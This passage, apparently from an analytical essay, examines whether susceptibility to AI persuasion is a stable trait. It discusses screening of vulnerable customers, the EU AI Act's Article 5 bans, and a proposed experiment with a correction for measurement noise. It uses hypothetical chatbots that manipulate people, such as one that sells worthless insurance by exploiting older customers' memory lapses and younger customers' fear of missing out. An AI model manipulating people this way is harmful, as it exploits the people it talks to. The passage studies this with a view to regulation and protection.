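In their meta-analysis, Hölbling and colleagues found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, but the results varied widely from study to study. The AI model, the form of the conversation and the topic together accounted for most of this variation. Because the variation is between experiments, it isn't evidence for the match account. Everyone in one experiment could be easier to persuade than everyone in another, even if the same kinds of people were the most susceptible in both.

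Two studies measured change over time, but their averages don't show whether everyone changed a little or the people who were already most trusting changed a lot. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who talked with an AI over a month. Their agreement with it rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while signs of independent thinking stayed rare, at around 7%. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study of relationship advice, which had 992 participants, repeated use changed people's views of the AI's competence and usefulness more than personalization did.

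Existing data could answer part of the question. Listeners in the attitude experiments with expert persuaders averaged about four conversations each, so researchers could check whether the people most persuaded by the AI were also the most persuaded by humans. The weekly Italian chats that Carrillo and colleagues recorded would allow a similar check over time, but only with one model and one topic per person. The models in those chats also were not told to argue for a particular position, and they were told to point out fallacies in the person's arguments.

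### Screening and the law

If susceptibility is a stable trait, a bank or chatbot company could use a questionnaire to find vulnerable customers and give them extra protection, such as a delay on large payments. In the shop example, 300 of the 400 people persuaded by the fixed message were hasty customers, so protecting all hasty customers would cover 75% of the people at risk. If the chatbot narrows the gap, hasty customers are 400 of the 700 people it persuades, or 57%. If it reverses the gap, they are 300 of the 700, or 43%, so most of the people who need protection don't get it.

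Screening is also dangerous because it produces a list of customers who are easy to persuade, which is useful to anyone who wants to persuade them, as the trade in "suckers lists" shows. If susceptibility depends mostly on a person's circumstances at the time, a company could respond to events instead of keeping such a list. For example, it might delay a payment when a customer is suddenly in a hurry to send her savings to someone new, regardless of her age or test scores.

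Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behavior, or is meant to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban fits the trait account well because it specifies in advance which kinds of people need protection.

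An adaptive persuader could find weaknesses outside these categories. A healthy, well-paid man of forty, for example, may be easy to flatter about his knowledge of wine. The same article separately bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That ban covers everyone, but a regulator would have to show that the technique was manipulative and not just persuasive, which could be difficult if the chatbot never lied to the man and he enjoyed the conversation.

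Adaptation also makes it harder to prove that a system exploited someone's age. Suppose a chatbot sells a worthless insurance policy to 40% of older customers and 40% of younger ones. It may have relied on the older customers forgetting what it had said earlier and on the younger ones fearing that they would miss out. A regulator would need to read the conversations to find these different tactics, because the sales rates are the same for both groups.

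### The missing experiment

To settle the question, researchers would have to test the same people more than once against both fixed and adaptive persuaders. They could recruit several thousand adults and measure their age, thinking style, knowledge and past losses to fraud some weeks beforehand. Each person would then have four sessions, two with each kind of persuader, in random order and on randomly assigned topics. A fifth session without persuasion would show how much opinions drift on their own.

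The fixed persuader would need to supply as much material as the adaptive one, since quantity has such a large effect. It could reuse messages that the adaptive AI wrote for someone else with a similar initial opinion. People would notice if a chatbot ignored their replies, so both versions could be a series of letters, with room for the reader to respond after each. Only the adaptive AI would use those responses in its next letter.

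Repeating each kind of session matters because a single session measures persuadability poorly. A person may move a long way because she is easily persuaded, but also because the topic bored her or she clicked carelessly. Suppose how far people move correlates at 0.3 between two fixed sessions, and also at 0.3 between two adaptive ones. Even if susceptibility were perfectly stable, the correlation between a fixed and an adaptive session would be only about 0.3. Researchers who saw only that figure might conclude that the ranking of who is most persuadable had mostly changed.

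Researchers can correct for measurement noise by dividing the correlation between fixed and adaptive sessions by the correlation between repeated sessions of the same kind. If both correlations are 0.3, the result is 1, and the same people are susceptible to both persuaders. If the correlation between fixed and adaptive sessions is 0.1 and the other is still 0.3, the result is about 0.33, and a person's response to a fixed message is a poor guide to how she will respond to an AI that adapts. Researchers could use the same sessions to check whether the gaps between groups had changed, but they would need many more people to detect a small change than to detect a difference in the averages.
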